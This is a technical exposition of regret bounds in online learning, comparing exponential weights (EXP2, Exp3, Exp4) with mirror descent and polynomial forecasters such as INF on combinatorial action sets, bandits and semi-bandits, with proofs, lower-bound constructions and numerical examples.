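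The lemma follows from a stronger claim: S shatters at least |S| groups, counting the empty one. A single action shatters only the empty group. If S is larger, its actions differ on some coordinate, and we split S into S₀ and S₁ by the value of that coordinate. By induction, the two halves shatter at least |S₀| and |S₁| groups, none of which contains the chosen coordinate. If only one half shatters a group, S shatters it too. If both halves do, S shatters that group and also the group formed by adding the chosen coordinate to it. So S shatters at least |S₀| + |S₁| = |S| groups. Only C(d,0) + … + C(d,k−1) groups have fewer than k coordinates, so a set with more actions than that must shatter a group of at least k.

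Now let k be the size of the largest group that S shatters. The lemma implies that |S| is at most C(d,0) + … + C(d,k), which is at most (ed/k)ᵏ. Therefore

ln |S| ≤ k (1 + ln(d/k)).

### The lower bound for any forecaster

The adversary divides the game into k blocks of n/k rounds, one block for each shattered coordinate. In each round it tosses a fair coin to give the block's coordinate a loss of 1 or −1, and it gives every other coordinate a loss of zero. Each action's loss is then −1, 0 or 1, which is within the limit, and every forecaster has an expected total loss of zero.

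The best action in hindsight uses a coordinate exactly when the losses in that coordinate's block have a negative sum. Such an action exists because S contains every pattern on these coordinates. In each block, it gains Cover's value for two actions, which is about 0.40√(n/k) for long blocks. Together, the k blocks force a regret of about 0.40√(kn).

The upper bound for EXP2 exceeds this by a factor of at most

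√(2n ln |S|) / (0.40√(kn)) ≤ 3.6 √(1 + ln(d/k)),

which is of order √(ln d) at most. The factor stays constant if S shatters a fixed share of its coordinates. The 20-stage chain, for instance, shatters one link from each stage, or half of all its links. EXP2 can lose a growing factor only if k is small compared with d while |S| is close to the maximum that the lemma allows. This is the case for m-sets with small m. They shatter every group of m items and no larger group, and there are at least (d/m)ᵐ of them.

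### Two hard sequences for m-sets

For m-sets with m ≤ d/2, Fan and colleagues prove that EXP2's worst-case regret is at least of order √(mn ln(d/m)) for every learning rate η, provided n ≥ m ln(d/m). As on the set with blocks, one loss sequence causes high regret when η is below η₀ = √(m ln(d/m)/n), and another does when η is above it.

If η is below η₀, the adversary uses the same loss vector in every round, giving m chosen items a loss of −1/m each. (The published proof gives these items a positive loss, but its next step requires a negative one.) The set of these m items has a loss of −1 per round, the lowest allowed. A random m-set contains only m²/d of them on average, which is at most one when m ≤ √d. Fan and colleagues show that EXP2 has regret of at least 1/80 per round during the first √(mn ln(d/m))/20 rounds, which is enough for the lower bound. If the game lasts long enough for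 EXP2 to concentrate on the best set, its total regret is about (ln |S|)/η, the entire start-up term of the upper bound.

If η is above η₀, the adversary puts losses on a single item. Alternating between 1 and −1 from the start would add little regret, because EXP2 initially chooses the item with probability only m/d. The adversary therefore first gives the item a loss of −1 for about ln(d/m)/η rounds. This warm-up multiplies the weight of every set containing the item by d/m, which raises the item's probability to between 1/2 and 2/3. The adversary then starts alternating. As in the two-expert game, each pair of rounds adds about η/4 to the regret when η is small, or ηn/8 over a long game. The warm-up can't reduce the regret, because the sets containing the item have a loss of −1 in each of its rounds and no forecaster can do better.

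### The mirror descent forecaster that avoids the loss

Another forecaster has regret of order √(n(m + ln(d/m))) on m-sets. It is mirror descent with

F(w) = Σᵢ (wᵢ² + (1/m) wᵢ ln wᵢ).

On the convex hull of the m-sets, F lies between −ln(d/m) and m, so the start-up term is at most (m + ln(d/m))/η, compared with order m ln(d/m)/η for EXP2. The difference comes from how long an item takes to rise from probability m/d to 1/2. If the item gains 1 in every round, EXP2 takes about ln(d/m)/η rounds, while the quadratic part of F alone would take about 1/η.

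The per-round term is roughly (η/2) Σᵢ ℓᵢ²/(2 + 1/(m wᵢ)), where the denominator is the second derivative of F in coordinate i. When a few items have large losses, the 2 in the denominator keeps the sum bounded. When the losses are spread over many items, none can be much larger than 1/m, because any m of them add up to at most 1. The entropy term 1/(m wᵢ) then bounds the sum by about Σᵢ m wᵢ/m² = 1. Fan and colleagues obtain a regret bound of √(18n(m + ln(d/m))).

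No forecaster can improve on this order. The m shattered items force a regret of order √(mn), and d/m disjoint sets, treated as experts, force one of order √(n ln(d/m)). EXP2 therefore exceeds the minimax regret by a factor of order

√( m ln(d/m) / (m + ln(d/m)) ).

This factor is bounded when m is fixed or is a fixed share of d. When m lies between ln d and √d, the factor is of order √(ln d), the largest consistent with the universal lower bound. The order is the same if m grows like d^a for any fixed a between 0 and 1, because ln(d/m) is still proportional to ln d.

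This doesn't contradict EXP2 being optimal on m-sets against L-infinity adversaries in long games, because those adversaries can force any forecaster to incur more regret than EXP2 incurs on the two sequences above.

### Choosing 100 of 10,000 items

Let d = 10,000, m = 100 and n = 1,000,000. There are about e⁵⁵⁷ sets, so the bound for EXP2 is √(2n · 557), or about 33,400, with η = 0.033.

The adversary can nearly reach this bound by using the full range of losses. If it gives one item a loss of 2 and subtracts 1/m from the loss of every item, sets containing that item have a loss of 1 and all others have a loss of −1. After a short warm-up, it alternates this loss vector with its negative for nearly the whole game. In the last 2% or so of rounds, it steadily rewards 100 chosen items, including the original one. The alternation adds almost ηn/2 to the regret and the ending adds almost (ln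 |S|)/η, so EXP2 has a regret of about 33,000 even with the best η.

The mirror descent bound with the constant 18 is 43,400, which by itself gives no reason to prefer that forecaster here. However, when m is at least √d/2, ordinary gradient descent with projection onto the hull is enough to guarantee regret of at most 2√(mn). Adding a constant to every item's loss doesn't change the algorithm's choices, and after a suitable shift the squares of the losses in each round add up to at most 4. The start-up term is at most m/(2η), and tuning η gives the bound.

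| Forecaster | Regret in 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Any forecaster, worst case | at least 7,980 |
| Gradient descent | at most 20,000 |
| EXP2 with the best η, worst case | about 33,000 |

The first row comes from the block argument. Using the full range of losses instead of single-item losses doubles the forced regret to 0.80√(mn).

EXP2 is thus worse than gradient descent by a factor of at least 1.65, which grows very slowly and would be about 2.7 for a million items out of 10¹². When m is far below √d, gradient descent loses its advantage, because an adversary can put a loss of 1/m on half of the items and −1/m on the rest, making the squared losses sum to d/m². Such losses require the entropy part of F.

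### Several expert problems at once

EXP2 is optimal when the forecaster plays m separate expert problems at once, choosing one expert in each and incurring the sum of the chosen experts' losses. If problem i has dᵢ experts, then |S| is the product of the dᵢ, and ln |S| is the sum of the ln dᵢ.

The adversary plays the problems one after another and gives problem i a share ln dᵢ / ln |S| of the rounds. With one problem of 4 experts and another of 256, the shares are one fifth and four fifths. Problem i then lasts nᵢ = n ln dᵢ / ln |S| rounds and forces a regret of order

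√(nᵢ ln dᵢ) = ln dᵢ · √(n / ln |S|).

This adds up to √(n ln |S|) over the problems, which is the order of the bound for EXP2. The constants also match if every problem has many experts and the game is long. When fair coin flips set each loss to 1 or −1, the regret is at least about √(2nᵢ ln dᵢ) in each problem, and therefore about √(2n ln |S|) in total.

For any N between 2d and 2ᵈ, with d at least 8 and n at least 3 ln N, Fan and colleagues use the same construction to build an acyclic network with at most d links and at most N routes that forces a regret of order √(n ln N). The network is a chain of stages, each with the same number of parallel two-link detours. They choose the numbers of stages and detours so that the logarithm of the number of routes is of order ln N. EXP2 is therefore optimal for the hardest network with given limits on links and routes. It may not be optimal on other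 networks, where the universal bound still leaves a possible factor of √(ln d).

### Why EXP2 on routes is mirror descent on links

The equivalence between EXP2 on acyclic networks and mirror descent on the links rests on the form of the dilated entropy,

ψ(w) = Σ over links e of wₑ ln(wₑ/w_u),

where w_u is the probability of reaching the node u from which link e starts. Suppose the forecaster draws its route link by link and leaves u by e with probability wₑ/w_u. The probability of a route is the product of these fractions. Its expected logarithm is ψ(w), so ψ is minus the entropy of the random route.

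The mirror descent step minimises η ℓ·w plus the Bregman divergence from the old w, subject to the condition that as much probability enters each intermediate node as leaves it. Each node v has a Lagrange multiplier λᵥ for its condition. For a link from u to v, setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(new wₑ/w_u) = ln(old wₑ/w_u) − ηℓₑ + λ_u − λᵥ.

Summing this equation along a route cancels the multipliers of all intermediate nodes. The multipliers of the start and destination remain, but they are the same for every route. The new probability of a route is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(−η × its loss), which is the EXP2 update.

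In the first round on the small network, for example, a delay of 1 on PA with η = ln 2 lowers the probability of leaving P by PA from 2/3 to 1/2. The packet still leaves A by AC or AD with probability 1/2 each, so the three routes have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, as in the original table.

Fan, Kroer and Farina (2024) had analysed this function for sequential games in *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning*. Earlier guarantees there covered only versions that put larger weights on decisions with more play still to come. Fan, Kroer and Farina showed that the version with all weights equal to 1 is strongly convex, which limits the per-round term.

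Plain negative entropy, the function behind LINEXP, also works on acyclic networks after some preparation, but with an extra factor of √(ln d) in the bound. The preparation uses the fact that every acyclic network has an equivalent one whose longest route has only on the order of ln |S| links. Fan and colleagues take this result from Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, a paper mainly about bandit feedback. They conjecture that describing the actions with additional coordinates can make negative entropy nearly optimal for other action sets too.

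### Losses that cannot be negative

Audibert and colleagues define the L2 limit for non-negative losses only. With that restriction, the universal lower bound is false. On the full hypercube, the all-zero action always has zero loss, so always playing it guarantees zero regret. EXP2 can have positive regret there at any learning rate because it chooses its first action at random.

On acyclic networks, the restriction reduces the regret the adversary can force by at most a factor of 2. Let D(u) be the smallest total loss of any route from node u to the destination, and replace the loss on each link from u to v with ℓₑ + D(v) − D(u). The new loss is never negative, because no route from u through v can have a smaller loss than the best route from u. The losses of all complete routes change by the same amount, so the regret stays the same, and every route's loss is now between 0 and 2. Halving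 these losses satisfies the L2 limit. The results for networks and for several expert problems therefore still hold, with smaller constants.

For m-sets, the adversary can make the constant loss vector non-negative. Instead of giving m items a loss of −1/m, it can give all other items a loss of 1/m. The alternating losses are harder to replace. To turn a loss of −1 on one item into non-negative losses, the adversary must add 1 to every item, and a set's loss could then be as high as m. The adversary could spread these losses over m rounds, but the regret would build up about m times more slowly.

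Single-item losses alone are no substitute. Nie, Kotłowski and Warmuth (2013), in *Online PCA with Optimal Regrets*, show that if non-negative losses add up to at most 1 over all items in each round, LINEXP has a regret of at most

m√(2n ln(d/m)/d) + m ln(d/m).

In the example with 10,000 items, this is about 3,500. Coin flips between 1 and −1 on single items would force any forecaster to have a regret of about 3,990. Non-negative losses are easier because the best set then loses at most nm/d in total. EXP2's bound based on the best action's loss is also low in this case, about 3,900.

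But an L2 adversary can combine losses on single items with small losses spread over many items, and EXP2 is then suboptimal on m-sets even without negative losses. The adversary picks a group of 2m items and first gives every item outside the group a loss of 1/m per round, until EXP2 rarely chooses those items. It then repeats a cycle of 3m rounds. In 2m of these rounds, each item in the group gets a loss of 1 in turn. In the other m rounds, every item outside the group gets a loss of 1/m, so that EXP2 still rarely chooses them.

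At the start of a cycle, EXP2 chooses each item in the group with probability 1/2. Each single-item loss shifts some probability to the items whose turn is still to come, so the later losses cost slightly more than 1/2. For small η, EXP2 loses about m + ηm/4 per cycle, while every m-set within the group loses exactly m. The regret grows by about η/12 per round. If the adversary ends the game with constant losses that favour m items of the group, it also collects almost the full start-up term, for a total of about

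(ln |S|)/η + ηn/12 ≥ √(n ln |S| / 3).

This has the same order as the upper bound for losses between 0 and 1, √(n ln |S| / 2). The upper bound for mirror descent still applies because non-negative losses are a special case, so EXP2's regret is again larger by a factor of order √(ln d). In the example, its regret is about 13,400 even with the best η, while gradient descent guarantees at most 10,000.

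The minimax regret also keeps its order. In each round, an adversary can choose at random between the two kinds of losses. With probability 1/3, every item outside the group loses 1/m, and otherwise one random item in the group loses 1. All items then have the same expected loss, so every forecaster loses n/3 on average. In a long game, the m items in the group with the smallest total losses together lose about 0.46√(mn) less than that. The other part of the lower bound, √(n ln(d/m)), needs only disjoint sets with losses of 0 or 1.

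A universal bound might still hold when losses are non-negative and all actions have the same number of ones, a condition that excludes the full hypercube. The proof by Fan and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it uses negative losses to reward single coordinates. The question appears unsettled.

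## Choosing one of K actions and seeing only its loss

In the multi-armed bandit problem, the forecaster chooses one of K actions and sees only that action's loss. For example, the operator of a website that shows one of K advertisements learns whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. The losses here lie between 0 and 1 under both limits on the adversary.

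Exponential weights still works if the forecaster replaces the losses it did not see with estimates, but its regret bound grows by a factor of about √K. It is also no longer optimal up to a constant factor, although it was with N experts and full information.

### Estimating the missing losses

Suppose the forecaster plays action i with probability p(i). The importance-weighted estimate of the loss ℓ(i) is

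ℓ̂(i) = ℓ(i)/p(i) if the forecaster plays i, and 0 otherwise.

The forecaster can compute this estimate for every action because it needs the true loss only for the action it played. The table shows the estimates for three actions.

| Action | Probability | True loss | Estimate if played | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.7 × 0.29 = 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
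| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |

The estimates equal the true losses on average, but a single estimate can be far off. The estimate for action 3 is 0 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1, so its average square is ℓ(3)²/p(3) = 8.1, ten times the square of the true loss. If the forecaster played action 3 with probability 0.001 instead, the estimate would be 900 whenever the forecaster played it.

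### Exp3 and the extra factor of √K

Exp3 runs exponential weights on these estimates. Auer and colleagues introduced it in 2002 with some uniform play mixed in, which Stoltz later found unnecessary. With η = 0.1 in the example, playing action 3 multiplies its weight by exp(−0.9), which lowers its probability from 0.1 to 0.043. Playing action 1 lowers its probability only from 0.7 to 0.694.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove that Exp3 has regret of at most √(2nK ln K). The proof applies the full-information analysis to the estimated losses. These can exceed 1, so Hoeffding's lemma does not apply, but the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 holds for all x ≥ 0. For every action k it gives

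Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i) ℓ̂ₜ(i) − Σₜ ℓ̂ₜ(k) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i) ℓ̂ₜ(i)².

The first sum on the left is the forecaster's actual loss, since in each round only the played action has a non-zero estimate and its probability cancels. The second has the true total loss of action k as its expectation. On the right, the average square of an estimate is ℓ(i)²/p(i), so the expectation of the inner sum is

Σᵢ p(i) · ℓ(i)²/p(i) = Σᵢ ℓ(i)² ≤ K.

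With full information the same sum would be Σᵢ p(i) ℓ(i)², which is at most 1 instead of K, so the extra √K in the regret comes from this step. When the forecaster sees only the chosen action's loss, its regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηnK/2, and setting η = √(2 ln K/(nK)) makes this √(2nK ln K). If the forecaster doesn't know n, it can use ηₜ = √(ln K/(tK)) in round t and still guarantee regret of at most 2√(nK ln K).

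For K = 100 and n = 10,000, the bound is 3,035, compared with 152 under full information. When n is less than 2K ln K, the bound exceeds n, so it guarantees nothing.

Exp3 takes little computation because only one weight changes in each round. Sato and Ito (2025), in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, store the weights in a binary tree where each inner node holds the sum of the weights below it. Drawing an action and updating its weight then takes O(log K) time. A second implementation takes constant expected time per round, and neither changes the regret.

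### The minimax rate

An adversary can force regret of order √(nK) on any forecaster. It secretly picks one action to have loss 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2 in each round, while every other action has loss 1 with probability (1 + ε)/2. Detecting that an action is better by ε takes about 1/ε² plays of it, but the forecaster can play each action only n/K times on average. If ε is around √(K/n), the forecaster often fails to find the better action, and each play of another action adds ε to the expected regret.

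Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi make this precise with a bound that, for small ε, is close to

nε (1 − 1/K − ε√(n/K)).

It follows that the minimax regret is at least √(nK)/20 for every K ≥ 2 and n ≥ K. For long games with many actions, the best choice of ε gives a lower bound of about √(nK)/4. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 245.

### A polynomial in place of the exponential

Audibert and Bubeck closed the gap of √(ln K) in 2009 with the Implicitly Normalized Forecaster, or INF. In its simplest version, INF plays action i with probability

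p(i) = 1/(η L̂(i) + c)²,

where L̂(i) is the estimated total loss of action i and c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In their later work on structured actions, Audibert and colleagues recognised INF as mirror descent. This version is LINPOLY with q = 2, run on estimated losses. After each update, the projection subtracts the same number from 1/√p(i) for every action.

*Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2021) describes this forecaster as minimising the estimated total loss plus a multiple of the convex function F(p) = −2 Σᵢ √p(i), which is the negative of a Tsallis entropy up to constants. The paper gives the regret bound 2√(2nK), which it credits to Abernethy and colleagues.

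The proof has the same two parts as for LINEXP. The starting probabilities are uniform, so the divergence of any single action from them is F(action) − F(uniform) = −2 + 2√K. This makes the start-up term at most 2√K/η. In each round, action i contributes

η p(i)^(3/2) ℓ̂(i)² / (1 + η ℓ̂(i) √p(i)) ≤ η p(i)^(3/2) ℓ̂(i)²,

and since the average square of the estimate is at most 1/p(i), the expected contribution is at most η√p(i). The square roots of K probabilities add up to at most √K, so the regret is at most 2√K/η + ηn√K. With η = √(2/n) this equals 2√(2nK).

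| | Exp3 | INF |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up term | (ln K)/η | 2√K/η |
| Contribution of an action with probability p | η/2 | η√p |
| All contributions in a round | ηK/2 | η√K |
| Regret bound | √(2nK ln K) | 2√(2nK) |

A rarely played action adds as much to Exp3's bound as a frequently played one, because its loss estimates are larger by just enough to offset their rarity. In INF, an action's contribution shrinks in proportion to √p, where p is the probability of playing it. INF has a larger start-up term, but the product of that term and the summed contributions has no logarithmic factor, unlike in Exp3.

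INF also keeps playing actions that look bad. Suppose that, with K = 100 and n = 10,000, 99 actions have equal estimated total losses and the last action's is 2,000 higher. Exp3 plays that action with probability 0.000023, and INF plays it with probability 0.00068, about 29 times as often. If the forecaster plays it and its loss is 1, its estimated total rises by about 43,000 in Exp3 and 1,460 in INF.

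### When INF has the better guarantee

INF has a smaller bound than Exp3 only if ln K exceeds 4, which requires at least 55 actions. Keeping the −2 in the start-up term lowers this threshold to 25. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, regret is at most 679 for Exp3 and 894 for INF, using the simpler bound for INF. With 100 actions the bounds are 3,035 and 2,828, so INF's is only 7% smaller. With a million actions, Exp3's bound is 1.86 times INF's.

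A better loss estimate halves the constant in INF's regret. Subtracting 1/2 from every action's loss leaves the regret unchanged but lowers the largest possible squared loss from 1 to 1/4, so the forecaster can use (ℓ(i) − 1/2)/p(i) as the estimate for the action it plays. Each round's contributions then add up to about η√K/4, and with η = √(8/n) the regret is about √(2nK).

Estimates can now be negative, and a large negative estimate for a very unlikely action would raise its probability too sharply. Zimmert and Seldin, who introduced such estimates, therefore return to ordinary importance weighting when an action's probability is below a threshold of order η². This correction adds regret of order K, regardless of the game's length. In long games, INF's regret bound is then smaller than the standard bound for Exp3 when there are three or more actions, and less than half as large when there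 are 100. The threshold works less well for Exp3, whose bound gives unlikely actions the same weight as all others.

### Exp3 cannot avoid the logarithm

So far we have compared only upper bounds, and Exp3's worst-case regret might be smaller than its upper bound. Gravin and colleagues' lower bound for exponential weights assumes full information, and the lower bound of order √(nK) applies to every forecaster. Neither shows whether Exp3's worst-case regret includes the factor √(ln K) or whether a better analysis could remove it.

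*Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (2026) refines the analysis so that an action with probability p contributes at most ηp/(p + η) per round, which is almost nothing when p is far below η. However, the term (ln K)/η remains, and the contributions still add up to order ηK when the probabilities are nearly uniform.

In fact, an adversary that reacts to the forecaster's draws can force Exp3 to incur the logarithm. To see this, we keep track of what the upper-bound proof discards. In each round, ln p(i) changes by −ηℓ̂(i) − ln Z, where Z is the factor by which the total weight shrinks. If the played action has probability p and loss 1, then −ln Z is close to η − η²/(2p) for small η. The expectation of 1/p over the actions that lose is simply their number. If all losses are 0 or 1, adding up the rounds therefore gives, up to lower-order terms when K is large and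 ηK is small,

regret against i ≈ (ln K + E[ln p(i) at the end])/η + (η/2) Σₜ E[number of actions that lose in round t].

The upper bound follows because ln p(i) is at most 0 and at most K actions can incur a loss in each round. The bound is nearly exact if almost every action incurs a loss in almost every round and Exp3 still ends up playing action i almost all the time.

The adversary can arrange both. For most of the game, it gives a loss of 1 to every action whose current probability is at least 1/(2K) and a loss of 0 to the others. Near the end, it gives a loss of 0 to one action i, chosen in advance, and a loss of 1 to all others until Exp3 has found i.

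Unlikely actions must be spared because one unlucky draw could otherwise make the probability of i so small that Exp3 would not choose it again before the game ended. An action incurs a loss only while its probability is at least 1/(2K), so one draw can reduce this probability by a factor of at most exp(2Kη). When ηK is small, action i therefore starts the final phase with probability close to 1/(2K) or higher. The final phase takes little more than (ln K)/η rounds, which is a small part of the game if n is much larger than K ln K and η is near its usual value.

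We still have to check that the adversary spares few actions. Suppose it spares an average fraction f of them per round. The average action then loses 1 − f per round. The spared actions together have probability at most f/2, so Exp3 loses at least 1 − f/2 and its regret is at least f/2 per round. The upper bound on its total regret grows only as √n, so f must approach zero in long games.

When η is small compared with 1/K, the regret is therefore close to (ln K)/η + ηnK/2, which is at least √(2nK ln K) for every η. If η is so small that the final phase does not fit into the game, Exp3 does not find a steadily better action in time, and its regret is of order n.

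Against reactive adversaries, Exp3's worst-case regret thus exceeds the minimax rate by a factor of order √(ln K), and the constant in its upper bound is tight for large K and n. INF's bound holds against the same adversaries. This calculation does not determine whether losses fixed in advance can make Exp3's regret equally large.

### Guarantees for a single run

All these results concern regret against the action that is best on average, which is a weaker measure than regret against the best action in each run. A guarantee may also need to hold with high probability, meaning that the regret exceeds the bound in at most a fraction δ of runs.

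Plain Exp3 is unsuitable for this purpose because its estimates vary too much. Exp3.P, also due to Auer and colleagues, mixes in some uniform play and deliberately makes the estimates too favourable. In terms of gains instead of losses, it adds β/p(i) to the estimated gain of every action in every round, whether or not it played the action. The bonus is largest for the actions it is least likely to play, about which it has the least information. For any given action, the estimated total gain is more than ln(1/δ)/β below the true total with probability at most δ, so the estimate for the best action is rarely much too low. The bonuses add about βnK to the regret.

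With suitable parameters, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that the regret of Exp3.P is at most

5.15 √(nK ln(K/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 actions, a million rounds and δ = 5%, this is about 142,000, whereas Exp3's bound on the average is about 30,300. By integrating over δ, they also obtain a bound of order √(nK ln K) on the stricter regret in expectation.

If the adversary fixes all losses in advance, the ln K is unnecessary. Audibert and Bubeck showed that a forecaster can then guarantee regret of order √(nK log(1/δ)), and Gerchinovitz and Lattimore proved a lower bound of the same order in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016). Audibert and Bubeck conjectured in 2010 that if the adversary reacts to past draws, no forecaster can avoid the ln K, even in the expected value of the stricter regret.

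Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026) prove in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* that when δ is small and the game is long, an adaptive adversary can force regret of order √(nK log(K/δ)) with probability at least δ. This is the m = 1 case of a theorem about m-sets. Exp3.P attains this order, so a method based on exponential weights is optimal here up to a constant.

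Their adversary secretly picks K/32 favourable actions and lowers their losses by up to ε, averaging 2ε/3 per round. It stops lowering an action's loss once the forecaster has played that action 4n/K times, so the forecaster can benefit in at most (K/32) · (4n/K) = n/8 rounds. A favourable action played fewer times than that keeps its lower loss for the whole game and beats the forecaster by order εn.

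To avoid this, the forecaster would have to use up the discount of every favourable action. It can play at most K/4 of the actions 4n/K times, so it has to find out which ones are worth the effort. Overlooking a single one is enough to cause high regret, and with order K actions to check, it can afford an error probability of only about 1/K for each. This takes about (log K)/ε² plays per action. If ε is a small multiple of √(K log K/n), 4n/K plays are too few, and with probability at least 3/4 some favourable action keeps its discount. The expected regret is then at least

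(2/3 − 1/4 − 1/8) εn = 7εn/24,

which is of order √(nK log K). The argument therefore also confirms the conjecture about the expected value of the stricter regret.

INF's bound without the logarithm still holds because it does not apply to the stricter regret. The action that keeps its discount depends on the forecaster's random draws and so varies between runs, which means there may be no single action that does well on average.

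### Combining N advisers

The goal is often to compete with rules for choosing actions rather than with single actions. A news site might have K articles and N rules that each recommend an article based on what is known about the visitor. Running Exp3 over the rules would give a regret bound of √(2nN ln N), which is useless for large N. This approach would also waste information, because the loss of an article in a given round is the loss of every rule that recommended it.

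Exp4 uses this information by keeping a probability q(j) for each adviser j and playing action i with the total probability p(i) of the advisers that recommend it. After observing the loss, it computes ℓ̂(i) as in Exp3 and assigns this estimate as the loss of every adviser that recommended action i. It then updates q by exponential weights. An adviser can also recommend a probability distribution over actions, and its estimated loss is then the average of the estimates ℓ̂(i) weighted by that distribution.

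The proof for Exp3 carries over with ln N in the start-up term. In the per-round term, the average squared estimate over the advisers is at most that over the actions, because squaring an average never gives more than averaging the squares. It is therefore still at most K in expectation, and the regret is at most

√(2nK ln N).

With 10 articles, 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 1,175. Running Exp3 with each rule as an action would give a bound of 11,754, which is more than the number of rounds.

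Kale improved the upper bound to order √(nK log(N/K)) in 2014. (For N close to K, one should read the logarithm as at least 1.) As *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) explains, the underlying forecaster is essentially a polynomial one of the INF type, with a Tsallis entropy whose exponent r lies between 0 and 1. The start-up term is then of order N^(1−r)/((1 − r)η) and the per-round term of order ηKʳ. With the best η, the regret is of order

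√( nK (N/K)^(1−r) / (1 − r) ).

Setting 1 − r = 1/ln(N/K) makes (N/K)^(1−r) equal to e, which gives Kale's rate. As N/K grows, r approaches 1 and the Tsallis entropy approaches the Shannon entropy used in exponential weights.

Seldin and Lugosi proved a lower bound of order √(nK log N/log K) in 2016 and conjectured that it was the true rate. Chase, Ito and Mehalel disproved the conjecture in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025) by raising the lower bound to order √(nK log(N/K)), which matches Kale's upper bound.

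The adversary groups the actions into about K/2 pairs and assigns about 2N/K advisers to each pair. In every round, exactly one action in each pair loses. Each adviser recommends an action from its pair at random, except for one secret adviser, which recommends the action that does not lose with probability 1/2 + ε. Playing either action in a pair reveals the losses of both, so the forecaster has full information within that pair. It still needs about log(N/K)/ε² rounds to find out whether any of the pair's advisers is better than chance, and it must examine the pairs one at a time. The search therefore takes about K log(N/K)/ε² rounds, which exceeds n if ε is a small multiple of √(K log(N/K)/n).

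The forecaster might still learn from changing advice in pairs it is not playing. To prevent this, the adversary repeats each pair's advice until the forecaster plays one of that pair's two actions, then draws new advice. Ito had earlier proved the same rate for forecasters that ignore the current round's advice when choosing an action.

Exp4's bound exceeds the minimax rate by a factor of order √(ln N/ln(N/K)). If there are at least K² advisers, the ratio under the root is at most 2, so Exp4 is optimal up to a constant. The factor grows only when N is close to K. If N = K and each adviser always recommends its own action, Exp4 is identical to Exp3 and has the same extra factor of √(ln K).

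This is the rate for the hardest advice, and lower regret can be possible for particular groups of advisers. Suppose each round belongs to one of s known categories, and the advisers are all Kˢ rules that assign an action to each category. Exp4 then has a regret bound of √(2nKs ln K), the same as running a separate copy of Exp3 in each category. Replacing those copies with copies of INF gives a bound of 2√(2nKs), again without the logarithm.

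## Seeing only the losses of the chosen coordinates

Under semi-bandit feedback, a forecaster on the small network sees only the delays on the links its packet used. It could treat the three routes as bandit actions and run Exp3, but this would ignore what the delays on shared links reveal about the other routes. EXP2 keeps this information by estimating each link separately. If q(i) is the probability that the chosen action uses coordinate i, the estimate is

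ℓ̃(i) = ℓ(i)/q(i) if the action uses i, and 0 otherwise.

This is importance weighting applied to coordinates instead of whole actions. An action's estimated loss is the sum of the estimates for its coordinates.

Suppose all three routes are equally likely, so that q is 2/3 for PA and DQ and 1/3 for the other links. With the delays used earlier (0.2 on PA, 0.4 on AD and 0.1 on DQ), playing the middle route gives estimated delays of 0.3, 1.2 and 0.15. The table shows the estimated loss of every route for each possible draw.

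| Route played | Upper | Middle | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.15 |
| Lower | 0 | 0.15 | 2.55 |
| Average = true loss | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Exp3 would instead estimate 2.1 for the middle route after playing it, and 0 for the other two.

### The bounds for EXP2

Let V be the action that EXP2 plays and V′ a second, independent draw from the same distribution. The full-information analysis, applied to the estimates, gives

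regret ≤ (ln |S|)/η + (η/2) Σₜ E[(ℓ̃ₜ·V′ₜ)²].

The square is a double sum of the terms ℓ̃(i) ℓ̃(j) V′(i) V′(j). Dropping the factor V′(i), which is at most 1, can only increase it. Averaging over V′ then turns V′(j) into q(j), and q(j) ℓ̃(j) is the loss that EXP2 actually incurred on coordinate j. The double sum is therefore at most the loss of the played action times Σᵢ ℓ̃(i). If no action can lose more than B in a round, the expected square is at most

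B · Σᵢ ℓ(i).

An L-infinity adversary can make both factors as large as d, while an L2 adversary keeps B at 1 but may still make the sum as large as d. With ln |S| ≤ d ln 2, the bounds are

- against L-infinity adversaries, (d ln 2)/η + ηnd²/2, which equals √(2d³n ln 2) at η = √(2 ln 2/(dn));
- against L2 adversaries, (d ln 2)/η + ηnd/2, which equals d√(2n ln 2) at η = √(2 ln 2/n).

Audibert and colleagues prove both bounds in their 2011 paper and credit the first, up to its constant, to 2007 work on shortest paths by György and others. The first bound is identical to EXP2's full-information bound, and the second is √d times its full-information counterpart.

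When every action has m ones, B is at most m and ln |S| is of order m log(d/m). EXP2's regret against L-infinity adversaries is then of order m√(dn log(d/m)), the rate that *Importance weighting without importance weights* quotes.

### LINEXP, LINPOLY and the rate √(mdn)

LINEXP and LINPOLY use the same estimates, with the coordinate weight wᵢ in place of q(i). In LINEXP's proof, the per-round term contains Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ̃(i)². Its expectation is Σᵢ ℓ(i)², which is at most d against an L-infinity adversary. The full-information proof also bounded the corresponding sum by d, because it replaced every weight by 1, so the regret bound is again d√(2n).

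Against L2 adversaries, the full-information proof used the bound Σᵢ wᵢℓ(i) ≤ 1, which relies on the weights being small. With estimated losses, the weights cancel and the sum can again reach d. For example, if no action contains more than one coordinate, an L2 adversary can give every coordinate a loss of 1.

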